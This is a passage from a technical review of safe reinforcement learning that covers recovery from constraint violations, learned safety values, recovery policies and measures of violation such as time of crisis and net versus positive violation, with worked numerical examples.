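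The cart-pole settings would also probably make recovery slow. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a step size of at most 0.001, the reduction that the $\alpha$ term requires from each update is at most 0.01% of the violation, or about 6% over the 600 updates of a run. Any faster recovery would have to come from the $\beta$ term or from a reward that happens to favor safer policies.

### The assumptions outside the feasible set

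The theorem about a single update assumes that the program has a solution at the current parameters. Mestres and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, the policies converge with probability one to points that satisfy the constraints and at which no small permitted change improves the reward. This second theorem also covers infeasible starts, but it requires further assumptions about the infeasible parameters.

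The most important one is that at every infeasible point, some update satisfies all the conditions of the program with room to spare. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version limited to one constraint, contains a simple test for this. In the notation used here, the update exists if

$$\|\nabla g(\theta)\|^2>2\alpha\beta\,g(\theta).$$

The slope must be steep enough for the size of the violation. A learner can use its estimates to check this condition at its current parameters, but the convergence theorem applies only if the condition holds at all infeasible parameters within the permitted range.

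The function with the ridge fails the test, and the robustness term makes the failure worse. With $\beta=0$, the program lacks a solution at only two infeasible points, the stuck point and the top of the ridge. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, it has no solution between about −0.20 and 1.06. A learner starting from $\theta=2$ therefore has no permitted update once it reaches 1.06, where the violation is 0.55, although small downhill steps could reduce the violation to 0.48. With $\alpha\beta=0.1$, the program lacks a solution only in two bands, from 0.01 to 0.25 and from 0.88 to 0.98.

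Mestres and colleagues show that a designer can always choose a suitable $\beta$ if the condition without the robustness term has a solution that satisfies it with some margin. At the stuck point, that condition has no solution, so no choice of $\beta$ helps. An implementation for infeasible starts therefore needs a fallback, perhaps a recovery step like CPO's while the slope is still usable and a restart once it isn't.

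Constraints can conflict even if each has a steep slope. Suppose one constraint is violated by 0.2 and requires a higher value of a parameter, while another is violated by 0.3 and requires a lower one. If their slopes are −1 and 1, the program requires $\xi$ to be at least $0.2\alpha$ and at most $-0.3\alpha$, even with $\beta=0$. The learner could repair either violation separately, but no small update reduces both as required.

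A more technical assumption concerns the gradients of the conditions that the chosen update only just meets. The number of linearly independent gradients must stay the same for nearby parameters and updates, so that the update doesn't jump when an estimate changes slightly. With one constraint, this holds if some update satisfies the constraint strictly. With several, it can fail where two gradients are parallel, because a slight change may make them independent.

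The convergence theorem also restricts the parameters to a ball around zero that must contain the first policy. A designer can meet this requirement by making the ball large enough, but the ball can't exclude the stuck point in the example, because any ball around zero that contains the start at 2 also contains 0.93.

The estimation errors must vanish as training goes on, which takes more and more episodes per update, and the step sizes must shrink toward zero. Smaller steps remove a smaller share of the violation, so a policy that still violates the constraints late in training recovers more slowly.

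These assumptions guarantee an eventual return to the feasible set, partly by ruling out infeasible stationary points, which real policies may have. Adding parameters can help a policy escape such points. If the policy in the example had a second parameter $\kappa$ that lowered the violation to $g(\theta)-\kappa$, it would no longer be stuck at 0.93, because raising $\kappa$ by 0.49 would make it feasible. A network with millions of parameters has many more directions to try, but nobody can check all its infeasible settings for stationary points, and the gradient may be too small to distinguish from noise long before it reaches zero.

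## Learning to recover when the recoverable states are unknown

The updates in the previous section lower a policy's expected cost, but the expected cost does not identify the states from which the system can still recover. Computing the viability kernel and the capture basin would identify them, but this requires a model of where every action leads. Suppose nobody has measured the brakes of the car that is 4 meters from the wall and closing at 6 m/s. If the brakes slow it by 6 m/s², it stops 1 meter short. If they manage only 4 m/s², it needs 4.5 meters and hits the wall. The learner can test the brakes far from the wall, but the result carries over only if the floor near the wall is equally dry. Otherwise, it has to brake near the wall to learn whether it can stop there, and it crashes if the state is unrecoverable.

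Researchers therefore let the learner collect such failures, usually in a simulator, and train neural networks to generalize from them to states the learner has not visited.

### A safety value and its sign

Zhang and Singh's group at MIT and Amazon uses a learned safety value for this purpose (Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*). Let $w(x)=-h(x)$ be the size of the violation in state $x$, which is positive outside the safe set and at most zero inside it. The safety value is the worst violation still to come under the best policy:

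$$V(x)=\min_{\pi}\,\max_{k\ge 0}\, w(x_k),\qquad x_0=x.$$

If $V(x)\le 0$, some policy keeps the system in the safe set forever, so the states with $V\le0$ make up the viability kernel. If $V(x)$ is positive, it is the smallest peak violation that any policy can achieve. For the car with good brakes, 4 meters from the wall and approaching at 6 m/s, $V$ is 4, because the car cannot stop until it is 1 meter from the wall and the rule requires it to stay at least 5 meters away.

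To choose an action without a model, the learner needs a value for each action as well. Let $Q(x,u)$ be the worst violation if the system takes action $u$ now and acts as well as possible afterward. It satisfies the recursion

$$Q(x,u)=\max\Big\{w(x),\ \min_{u'}Q(x',u')\Big\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state. The worst violation is either the present one or the worst one from the next state on. Every recorded step supplies $x$, $u$, $w(x)$ and $x'$, which is all the recursion requires. Finding the minimum is hard for a robot with dozens of joints, so a second network, the backup policy $\mu$, learns to propose the action with the lowest $Q$. The first network then moves its estimate toward the target

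$$y=(1-\gamma)\,w(x)+\gamma\max\big\{w(x),\,Q(x',\mu(x'))\big\},$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 that helps the repeated updates converge.

The discount introduces an error. Suppose the car takes one action per second and is 16 meters from the wall, closing at 12 m/s. Under full braking it stops after two seconds, 4 meters from the wall, so the true safety value is 1. With $\gamma=0.99$ the discounted value is 0.85, which is still correctly positive. With $\gamma=0.9$ it is −0.47, so the estimated kernel includes this state even though the car is bound to break the rule. Discounting can only lower the value, so by itself it can add bad states to the estimated kernel but never removes good ones.

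A poor backup policy has the opposite effect. If it fails to choose the braking action that would save the car, the target is too high and a recoverable state appears unrecoverable. The network's own errors can make $Q$ too high or too low, but a search for the lowest $Q$ favors actions whose danger the network underestimates, especially those that are rare in its training data. Each target also depends on the estimate for the next state, so an error near the wall spreads to the states from which the car approaches the wall.

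Zhang and colleagues counter this by letting the backup policy take control in some training runs and recording the results. When they left those runs out in a simple test, the average share of safe runs fell from 100% to 84%, and results varied widely between repetitions. They also require $Q$ to be below zero by a margin, and describe the result as a practical estimate, not a certificate.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* avoids the search over actions by learning a risk function for the current policy instead of the best one. If every violation counts fully and nothing is random, the risk is $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation, and zero if there is never a violation. In an emergency-braking task, the resulting policy stayed safe when started from any of the tested states and came within 1.05% of the best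 possible performance on average. This risk function is less suited to recovery because it rates a state as dangerous if the current policy would fail from there, even if a better policy could recover. Early in training, it may rate almost every state as dangerous.

### Different objectives inside and outside the kernel

An estimated kernel lets the learner pursue different goals in different states. If $V(x_0)\le0$, the learner maximizes reward among policies that never violate the constraint. If $V(x_0)>0$, it ignores the reward and minimizes the violation.

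An earlier method, Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (2022), divided the problem the same way and minimized the peak violation outside the kernel. Ganai, Gong and colleagues objected in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that a policy trained this way may never return to safety. Their method, RESPO, minimizes the discounted sum of violations instead.

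Suppose a delivery robot stands 1 meter inside a forbidden zone, and the only way out passes a point 3 meters inside. A policy that minimizes the peak violation stays put forever, since leaving would raise the peak from 1 to 3. Now suppose the policy instead minimizes the discounted sum of violations, with discount factor $\gamma$. If the robot spends one step at the deeper point on its way out, the sum is $1+3\gamma$ for leaving and $1/(1-\gamma)$ for staying, so leaving is better whenever $\gamma$ exceeds two thirds. Ganai and colleagues prove a general version for systems without randomness: if some policy can reach lasting safety in finite time, the optimal policy for their objective also does, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1. The theorem covers the exact optimum, which a trained network may not reach.

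If the dynamics are random, RESPO learns the probability $\phi(x)$ that the system will violate the constraint even under the safest policy, using

$$\phi(x)=\max\big\{\mathbf 1[x\text{ is unsafe}],\ \mathbb E\,\phi(x')\big\}.$$

The two objectives then receive weights of $1-\phi$ and $\phi$. At $\phi=0.3$, for example, 70% of the weight goes to earning reward under the constraint and 30% to reducing violations. The estimate of $\phi$ has to update more slowly than the policy, or it settles on what the current, partly trained policy can achieve. But if it updates too slowly, the penalty for violations grows very large in the meantime. In tests, both problems made the policy overcautious.

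On simulated benchmarks, Ganai and colleagues report that RESPO had zero violations with a running robot and the highest reward of any constrained method. In a task with buttons and moving obstacles, the 2022 method earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times the violations. When they kept RESPO's estimate of $\phi$ but went back to minimizing the peak, total violations rose sharply. That fits their argument, though total violation is also what RESPO is built to minimize.

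FAITH returns to peak harm but changes where safety enters. In RESPO, one policy has to learn both to earn reward and to avoid violations, and the two goals can pull its parameters in opposite directions. FAITH gives each goal its own network. A task policy proposes an action $u_{\text{task}}$, and a filter network replaces it with an action $u$ chosen to make

$$\|u-u_{\text{task}}\|^2+\lambda\max\{0,\,Q(x,u)+\delta\}$$

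small, where $\delta$ is the safety margin and $\lambda$ a large weight. In the estimated kernel, the filter makes the smallest change that brings $Q$ down to $-\delta$. Where no action achieves that, the second term dominates and the filter picks nearly the least harmful action. An ideal filter comes within $D^2/\lambda$ of the lowest possible $Q$, where $D$ is the greatest distance between two actions. The task policy trains on reward alone, with the filter switched on, so it learns to work with the corrections. When Zhang and colleagues trained it without the filter in a driving task, its return fell from 19.2 to 9.0.

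Their simplest test is an object on a line that must stay within 1 unit of the center, while the reward pulls it toward points 2 units out. Of 4,096 random starts, 350 lay outside the kernel. FAITH kept all the others safe. From the 350, its mean peak violation was 0.1499, the same as the mathematically optimal controller's. But the result depends on $\lambda$. At a quarter of the chosen maximum, almost no run stayed safe.

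In the larger test, a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints had to keep every part of its body out of a zone representing a person. The comparison method was a barrier filter based on a simplified model of the robot. The table shows the filter settings with the highest safety rate, with ties broken by higher return.

| Task and method | Safe runs | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, no filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
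| Walking, barrier filter | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Walking, FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |
| Pushed at the start, no filter | 21.53% | 123 |
| Pushed at the start, barrier filter | 84.52% | 116 |
| Pushed at the start, FAITH | 85.45% | 80 |

In the walking task, FAITH's lead in safety over the barrier filter was less than one percentage point and could be due to chance. FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return. After a hard push, the robot fell away from the person instead of keeping its balance, which explains the lower return. In the runs where every method failed, FAITH's mean peak violation was 0.153, compared with 0.165 to 0.175 for the barrier filters, a small difference given how much the runs varied.

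FAITH also has the weakness that Ganai and colleagues described. Once the car has stopped 1 meter from the wall, $Q$ equals 4 for every action that takes it no closer. The filter then has no basis for changing the task policy's choice, and the car backs out only if the reward favors doing so. The experiments measured how deep the violations were but not how long they lasted.

### Learning which starts can be made safe

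Even if every method tried from a given start fails, a better policy might have recovered. This makes it hard to choose which starts to train on. If starts are chosen at random, the learner rarely encounters the difficult ones. If it always trains on the worst case, it may train only on starts from which no policy can recover, such as a car entering a snowstorm at high speed, and learn nothing about the rest.

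*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) proposes Feasibility-Guided Exploration, which learns a policy together with the set of starting conditions from which the system can stay safe. A starting condition can include the weather or the speed of other cars as well as the system's own state. The method relies on the fact that, if nothing is random, one safe run proves the system can stay safe from that start for the length of the run, while a failure may only reflect a poor policy.

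The method trains a classifier on a mixture of recent runs and a permanent list of starts that some earlier policy has handled safely. Suppose each source makes up half of the mixture, a start on the list is equally common in both halves, and the current policy handles it safely with probability $p$. An ideal classifier then gives that start a score of $(1+p)/2$, which is at least one half even if the current policy can no longer handle it. A start that has never produced a safe run scores zero, whether no policy can save it or some policy could but none has yet.

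Training draws on three groups of starts: random ones, ones the classifier doesn't yet count as manageable, and ones on the list that the current policy seems likely to fail. The second group extends the list, though the learner inevitably wastes some runs on hopeless cases. The third prevents forgetting. In a test with a hopping robot, the method eventually devoted a third of its runs to a gap between two platforms, and the robot learned to cross it. Removing the second group left the policy in a driving test able to handle far fewer difficult starts, and removing the third made training unstable.

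So and colleagues report over 50% more coverage of difficult starts than the best existing method. They count a start as difficult if random sampling did not make it safe in any repetition but at least one of the tested methods did. These starts are a reasonable substitute for the unknown kernel, but using them favors whichever method discovers the most, because its discoveries enlarge the set on which all methods are scored. In most of the test environments, the new method found nearly all the starts that only one method could make safe. The count excludes starts that no method made safe, even if they could be made safe.

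The method also ends each run at the first violation, so the learner finds out more about the kernel but gets no practice in returning to it from outside.

### A separate recovery policy

Another approach uses a recovery policy for that job. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) study legged robots that learn to walk. The safe set contains postures close to upright, and the hard limit is a fall. While the robot is in the safe set, the learning policy controls it. When it leaves, a fixed recovery policy takes over until the robot is upright again or has fallen.

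Sharing control with a recovery policy complicates learning. Ordinary updates make actions more likely if good results follow them, so a learner that treats the recovery policy's actions as its own is updated on choices it did not make. SafeExplorer leaves the recovery policy's steps out of the policy gradient but still counts their consequences, so an action by the learner that led to a rescue or a fall receives its share of credit or blame.

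This correction doesn't teach the learning policy how to act outside the safe set, so SafeExplorer also trains it to imitate the recovery policy. When an intervention ends with the robot upright, this training makes the learning policy more likely to choose the same actions in the same states. The outcome gate gives zero weight to actions from interventions that end in a fall.

The gate mattered most for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose recovery policy failed in 8.7% of interventions. All ten training runs with the gate reached the target reward, while no variant without it reached the target in more than two runs. The recovery policy succeeded in 91% of interventions in one run with the gate and 70% in one run without it, which suggests that the learner with the gate had moved toward states where its weak recovery policy worked.

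A recovery policy can also be too weak to help. Daneshmand and colleagues tested candidate policies for a two-legged robot on 200 states from which an unassisted robot nearly always fell within 20 steps, and counted how many of those states each policy recovered from. They then used each policy in ten training runs of 8 million steps.

| Share of falling robots saved | Falls in training | Final reward |
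|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 37,954 | 848 |
| 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

The two weaker recovery policies caused about three times as many falls as using none. If each departure from the safe set is independent, a robot with a 72% chance of rescue falls within four departures on average, and one with a 97% chance falls after about 33. That alone doesn't explain why the weak policies caused more falls than having no recovery policy. The rewards suggest that the learner never learned to walk, probably because the recovery policy kept taking over in states that the learner could have learned to handle with practice.

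The effect depends on when the recovery policy takes over. The results in the table come from a tight trigger that fired at small deviations. An earlier version of the trigger was poorly calibrated and seldom fired. With that version, the 58% policy led to only 1.1 to 1.45 times as many falls as no recovery policy. It also missed many collapses, so even the 97% policy prevented few falls. The evidence comes from one simulated robot and three recovery policies, and the success rate at which a recovery policy starts to help could lie anywhere between 72% and 97%.

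### Safe starts hidden in the training

One objection to these methods is that they still assume a safe start, only less visibly. This is largely true of SafeExplorer. Its episodes begin inside the safe set, and its recovery policy plays the same role as the conservative prior policy of Wendl and colleagues, though without a guarantee. That recovery policy had to be trained first, from random poses and with many falls, which Daneshmand and colleagues count openly.

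| Robot | Falls without recovery policy | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the recovery policy | Reduction without the last column's falls | Reduction with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

When many training runs share one recovery policy, the falls from pretraining it are spread across them. Over 40 runs, the reductions rise to 200-fold, 29-fold and 18-fold. Pretraining therefore makes sense for a fleet of similar robots, or if the early falls can happen in a simulator. It helps a single robot much less if that robot has to learn everything on its own hardware.

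Feasibility-Guided Exploration does not need a policy or start known to be safe in the long run. But a start that already breaks the constraint counts as an immediate failure, so the method can only learn to handle starts that satisfy the constraint at time zero. It also requires an operator who can return the system to any chosen start. If the system were a real car 4 meters from a wall, such an operator could move the car elsewhere instead of relying on a learned recovery.

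FAITH and RESPO come closest to not needing a safe start. Neither requires an initial safe policy, and both have an objective for states outside the kernel. FAITH's simplest test included such states from the beginning of training. Some of its other tests were easier. In the walking task, the robot began at rest outside the protected zone and could have stayed safe by standing still. FAITH's theorem that filtering sacrifices no reward holds only for starts in the kernel and a perfect filter.

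Both methods still learned by violating constraints in simulators, where a violation harms nobody and a reset undoes it. An accurate simulator is a sound replacement for a safe start, but building one requires knowing the dynamics well enough to program them, and the original difficulty returns wherever the real system differs. Zhang and colleagues did run their policies on a physical humanoid, which kept its balance after a light push and fell away from the protected boxes after a strong one. They present these runs as demonstrations and give no failure rates. Ganai and colleagues leave several problems open for real-world use, including limiting violations during training, guaranteeing safety for a system that has a single lifetime and no resets, and ensuring that a policy whose task changes does not forget which states it can keep safe.

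## Measuring the harm done before safety is reached

An unsafe system does harm until it recovers, and so does a policy that keeps running while a learner corrects it. Choosing between two recoveries requires a measure of this harm. Several measures exist, and they can rank the same recoveries differently.

### Time, depth and total

Doyen and Saint-Pierre (1997), in *Scale of viability and minimal time of crisis*, introduced the time of crisis, the least total time that a system must spend outside the safe set $K$. For a system that starts at $x_0$ and follows the trajectory $x_u(t)$ under the actions $u$, it is

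$$\theta(x_0)=\inf_{u}\int_0^{\infty}\mathbf 1[x_u(t)\notin K]\,dt .$$

The integrand is 1 while the system is outside $K$ and 0 while it is inside, so a slight violation counts as much as a deep one. Two other measures take depth into account. Peak violation is the largest value of the violation $w=-h$ before the system reaches $K$, and cumulative violation is the integral of $w$ over the time spent outside $K$.

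The car that starts 4 meters from a wall, closing at 6 m/s, brakes for 1 second, stops 1 meter from the wall, and backs out to the 5-meter line in another 1.15 seconds. It therefore spends 2.15 seconds outside the safe set, and its peak violation is 4 meters. The violation is $1+6t-3t^2$ while the car brakes and $4-3t^2$ while it reverses, with $t$ counted anew in each phase, so the cumulative violation is

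$$\int_0^{1}(1+6t-3t^2)\,dt+\int_0^{1.15}(4-3t^2)\,dt\approx 3.0+3.1=6.1\ \text{meter-seconds}.$$

No other maneuver does better on any of the three measures, because full effort keeps the car as far from the wall as possible at every moment.

Most recoveries involve a trade-off. Suppose a server room is 1 degree over its temperature limit because the cooler is failing. A technician can keep the old cooler running until the night air cools the room, turn it off for repair, or replace it, which leaves the room without cooling for a short time. For simplicity, the temperature in each case stays constant until the room is back within its limit.

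| Choice | Hours over the limit | Peak, degrees over | Total, degree-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it going | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Repair | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Replace | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Each choice is best by one measure, and the right measure depends on how heat damages the servers. The total excess heat matters if wear builds up in proportion to it, while the peak matters if a chip fails at 5 degrees over the limit.

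The elimination method for viability kernels can also compute the time of crisis. Doyen and Saint-Pierre proved that the problem is equivalent to a viability problem with one more variable. That variable counts down in seconds while the system is outside $K$ and stays constant while it is inside. The time of crisis is the smallest starting value for which the variable never drops below zero, which for the car is 2.15 seconds. The extra variable adds to the already heavy computation that the grid method requires.

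### When the fastest way to lasting safety is not the least harmful

Bayen and Rapaport note that the time of crisis never exceeds the time needed to reach the viability kernel, and that the two are equal if the system can stay safe from every state in $K$. Otherwise they can differ. Suppose one path spends six days in violation and then enters the kernel. Another spends two days in violation, eight days in safe states where safety can't last, and one more day in violation before entering the kernel. The first path reaches the kernel five days sooner but spends twice as long in violation.

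*About viability and minimal time crisis problem for the Lotka-Volterra prey-predator model* finds this difference in a classic model of two animal populations. Bayen (2016), in *Minimisation du temps de crise et applications*, gives the equations, in which $x$ is the number of prey and $y$ the number of predators:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(r-ay),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=y(bx-m-u).$$

Predators die naturally at a rate $m$, and a manager can add to this by culling at a rate $u$. The safe set contains the states in which the prey population is above a threshold. The study derives the best culling strategy for reaching the kernel soonest and the best one for minimizing the time of crisis. For a large set of starting populations, the second strategy leaves the prey below the threshold for less time.

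A possible reason, based on the equations, is that culling predators when both species are scarce lets the prey multiply faster and ends the shortage sooner. But the larger boom in prey then feeds more predators, which makes the next shortage deeper. Sparing the predators prolongs the present shortage but dampens later swings.

If only time in violation matters, a manager who trusts the model should minimize the time of crisis. A manager who expects surprises has a reason to aim for the kernel instead, because the time of crisis treats a state that is safe now but bound to become unsafe as no worse than one that can stay safe.

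The time of crisis is also useful when lasting safety is impossible, as long as the manager measures it over a fixed period. In one of Bayen's examples, a point circles the origin at between 1 and 3 radians per second, and the lower half of the circle is unsafe. If the point crosses the lower half at full speed and the upper half at the lowest speed, it is unsafe for a quarter of the time, compared with half at a steady speed. Bayen's more practical example is a tank in which two strains of microbes compete. No flow of nutrients keeps the first strain above its required level forever, but a well-timed flow can lengthen the periods when the strain is above that level.

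### The cost of restoration

Martin extends the time of crisis to cover failed recoveries and other kinds of cost. The manager chooses a deadline $T$. A trajectory that keeps the desired property throughout has a cost of zero, and one that lacks the property at time $T$ has an infinite cost. For any other trajectory, the manager decides what counts as a cost. The cost of restoration from a given state is the lowest cost of any trajectory that starts there.

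Resilience is the inverse of the restoration cost after the worst shock the manager anticipates. If that shock would move the system to a state with a restoration cost of 4, the resilience is 1/4. Resilience is infinite if the system would still be in the kernel after the shock, and zero if it could not recover by the deadline.

For the lake that phosphorus from farms turns murky, one of Martin's cost functions is

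$$c_1\times(\text{years murky})+c_2\times(\text{farmers' losses}),$$

where the losses are the amount by which the phosphorus input falls short of what the farmers need, added up over the years. Martin computed the results for two pairs of weights. The table applies them to two invented recoveries.

| Recovery | Years murky | Farmers' losses | Cost with $c_1=0.3$, $c_2=17$ | Cost with $c_1=1.5$, $c_2=5$ |
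|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 15.0 |
| Fast | 6 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 10.0 |

The first pair of weights favors the gradual recovery, in which people who use the lake bear the harm, while the second favors the fast recovery, in which farmers bear part of it. The model can't determine the weights, so someone has to decide how to weigh farmers' losses against years of murky water. Martin also leaves out the cost of changing the farm rules, on the grounds that the managing institution bears it.

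In *Recovering viable fisheries*, Martinet, Thébaud and Doyen (2006) set a separate constraint for each such interest. In their model of the langoustine fishery in the Bay of Biscay, the stock must be at least 5,000 tons, the fleet at least 100 vessels, and the yearly profit at least 130,000 euros per vessel. They compare recovery paths by how long they take and how much profit the fleet makes during recovery.

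They also examined a planner that maximizes only total profit over time. The fishery ends up in good condition, with 190 vessels earning 222,000 euros each, but getting there takes 3 to 25 years. If the fleet is too large at the start, the plan alternates between years of maximum fishing and years of none. In their profit formula, a vessel that stays in port for a year loses its fixed costs of 70,000 euros. This plan repeatedly breaks the constraint that protects individual crews.

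### Error cancellation in training

When a learner corrects a policy, the harm comes from all the episodes it runs before the policy is feasible. Let $v_k=J_c(\pi_k)-d$ be the amount by which the expected cost of the policy in episode $k$ exceeds its limit. It is negative if the policy is safer than required. Researchers have added these amounts up in two ways:

$$\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{T}v_k\Big]_+\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{k=1}^{T}[v_k]_+ ,$$

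where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. The left-hand formula gives the net violation, and the right-hand one the positive violation.

Net violation lets costs below the limit offset costs above it, which *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) calls error cancellation. The self-parking car has a cost limit of 2. Its policy of stopping too close to the garage wall has a cost of 5.9, and staying in the street has a cost of zero. If it stops too close every third day and stays in the street otherwise, its average cost is 1.97. Over 300 days, the car blocks the passage 100 times, but its net violation is zero, while its positive violation is 390.

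Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, do not consider a system safe in practice if it offsets constraint violations in some episodes by satisfying the constraints with room to spare in others. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, object that a car that avoids a collision does not undo an earlier crash.

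Net violation lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones, which is a practical problem for primal-dual methods because their policies can swing back and forth across the limit as the penalty rises and falls. According to *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), earlier methods of this type guarantee only that the average policy is safe, and can be fully unsafe in half of the episodes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) still uses net violation.

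A bound on total positive violation also limits how often serious violations occur. If the total is at most $V$, at most $V/\varepsilon$ episodes can exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more. Ignoring constants, a bound that grows as $\sqrt T$ reaches 1,000 after a million episodes, so at most 10,000 of them, or 1%, can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. The bound in *Truly No-Regret Learning* grows as about $T^{0.93}$, which gives a maximum of 3.8 million such episodes. This is more than the million episodes run, so the bound rules nothing out. By the same rough calculation, it becomes informative only after more than $10^{14}$ episodes.

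### How much violation is unavoidable

Knowing a safe policy in advance changes what a learner can guarantee. The table shows bounds for learners with a finite number of states and actions, leaving out logarithmic factors and dependence on problem size. Lost reward is relative to the best feasible policy, $\rho$ is the largest margin by which any policy satisfies all the constraints, and $d$ is now the margin of the known safe policy.

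| What the learner has to start with | Positive violation after $T$ episodes | Lost reward |
|---|---|---|
| Some feasible policy exists | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| A policy with margin $\rho$ exists, but the learner doesn't know it | constant, about $1/\rho^4$ | $\sqrt T/\min(\rho,\rho^2)+1/\rho^4$ |
| The learner knows a policy with margin $d$ | zero | $\sqrt T/\rho+1/(d\rho)$ |

The first two rows come from Stradi and colleagues, and the third from *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026). All three results hold with high probability. Stradi and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that, without further assumptions, no learner whose average loss of reward shrinks toward zero can achieve zero violation, even in problems with a single state.

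For the middle row, their algorithm first searches for a safe policy. One learner proposes policies that reduce the violation, while another looks for the constraint that these policies violate most. The search ends once the recorded costs are far enough below the limits to rule out luck. The algorithm then picks at random among all the policies it has tried, uses this random choice as its known safe policy, and violates no constraints from then on. All the harm occurs during the search, whose length doesn't depend on $T$.

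That length can still be very large. The bound scales with $1/\rho^4$, so halving $\rho$ multiplies it by 16. With $\rho=0.1$, this factor is 10,000, which $\sqrt T$ reaches only after 100 million episodes. For a system that runs for fewer episodes, the constant guarantee may be weaker than the $\sqrt T$ one.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) had earlier proved a constant bound without a known safe policy, but only for net violation. Its method tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks over time, so that extra caution in some episodes makes up for violations in others. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) also uses a shrinking margin, but the margin shrinks no faster than the learner's errors, which keeps positive violation nearly constant.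 The tradeoff is a loss of reward that grows as $T^{5/6}$. After a million episodes, $T^{5/6}$ is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt T$.

A learner that knows a safe policy can avoid violations altogether, but it gives up some reward to do so. Zuo and Stradi prove that no safe algorithm can improve on the last row by more than logarithmic factors. Their method first uses the known policy to find one with at least half the best possible margin, which takes about $1/(d\rho)$ episodes, or about 200 for $d=0.01$ and $\rho=0.5$.

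But "zero violation" here means only that the expected cost of each episode is within the limit, so individual episodes can still exceed it. Before each episode, the algorithm that Zuo and Stradi build on tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to run the safe policy or an experimental one. If the experimental policy may cost up to $c$, the safe one costs $\beta$ and the limit is $\alpha$, it chooses the safe one with probability $(c-\alpha)/(c-\beta)$. For the parking car, this is $3.9/5.9$, or 66%. The car would then block the passage on about one day in three, but no violation would be recorded because the expected cost before each toss is exactly the limit of 2. Counting only the positive part prevents safe episodes from offsetting unsafe ones, but the safe outcome of a coin toss can still offset the unsafe outcome of the same toss.

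Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, count the options that the learner actually tries. They prove a lower bound for any learner that rarely makes poor choices in the long run, whatever the true risks are. Suppose an option offers more reward than the best safe one, but causes harm with probability $p$ when the limit is $q$. Over $T$ trials, the learner must try it at least about

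$$\frac{\ln T}{p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}}$$

times. The denominator is small when $p$ and $q$ are hard to tell apart.

The simulations use data from a trial of an arthritis drug. The 300 mg dose helped 53.7% of patients, but 29.3% got infections. With the infection rate limited to 21%, the best safe dose was 75 mg, which helped 46.9%. For a trial of 50,000 patients, the formula implies that about 570 must receive the unsafe dose, leading to about 47 more infections among them than the limit allows. These figures are rough because the theorem describes what happens as trials become very long.

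A learner that gave up on the 300 mg dose much sooner would also give up on it if it were safe. The harm is therefore unavoidable only for a learner that must find a nearly optimal option. Giving everyone a placebo would avoid the harm but leave the patients untreated.

This bound grows with $T$, while Stradi and colleagues' bound stays constant. The two are compatible because a learner can keep trying unsafe options as part of a random mixture whose average cost is acceptable. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations with 50,000 rounds, two methods that constrain the average cost chose unsafe options at least 8,000 times, while a method that judges each option separately did so about 550 times.

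### The price of evidence

The theorems describe growth rates, but an operator needs a figure for a particular correction. Take again the policy that starts 0.4 over its cost limit and needs 29 updates, each removing 10% of the violation, to get below 0.02. If the learner runs 1,000 live episodes before each update to estimate the direction, the total excess cost is

$$1000\times0.4\times\frac{1-0.9^{29}}{0.1}\approx 3{,}800 .$$

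If each unit over the limit meant one injury, this training run would injure 3,800 people, over half of them during the first seven updates, when the policy is at its worst.

Fewer episodes would do less harm but give noisier estimates. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 1, then 1,000 episodes measure the average to within a standard error of 0.03. That is more precise than necessary at the beginning, when the violation is 0.4, but not precise enough at the end, when it is 0.02. The operator could instead choose the number of episodes so that the standard error is always half the violation. This takes 25 episodes before the first update and about 9,100 before the last. The total rises from 29,000 to 48,000 episodes, but the excess cost falls to about 1,800 because most of the episodes run when the policy is nearly safe. The real reduction may be smaller, since estimating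 a gradient takes more data than estimating an average.

Logged data could replace some live episodes. If the unsafe policy has already been in service, its records can supply the first update with no new harm, which avoids 400 units of excess cost. After that the policy has changed, and the learner has to reweight the old episodes. Suppose the average squared weight per step is 1.01 after one update, and its excess over 1 grows with the square of the number of updates. For episodes of 51 steps, 1,000 old episodes are then worth about 600 new ones after one update, 135 after two and 12 after three. Logs therefore help most at the start, which is also when live data does the most harm. Even if the learner reuses the old episodes in all of these updates, the excess cost falls only to about 3,150.

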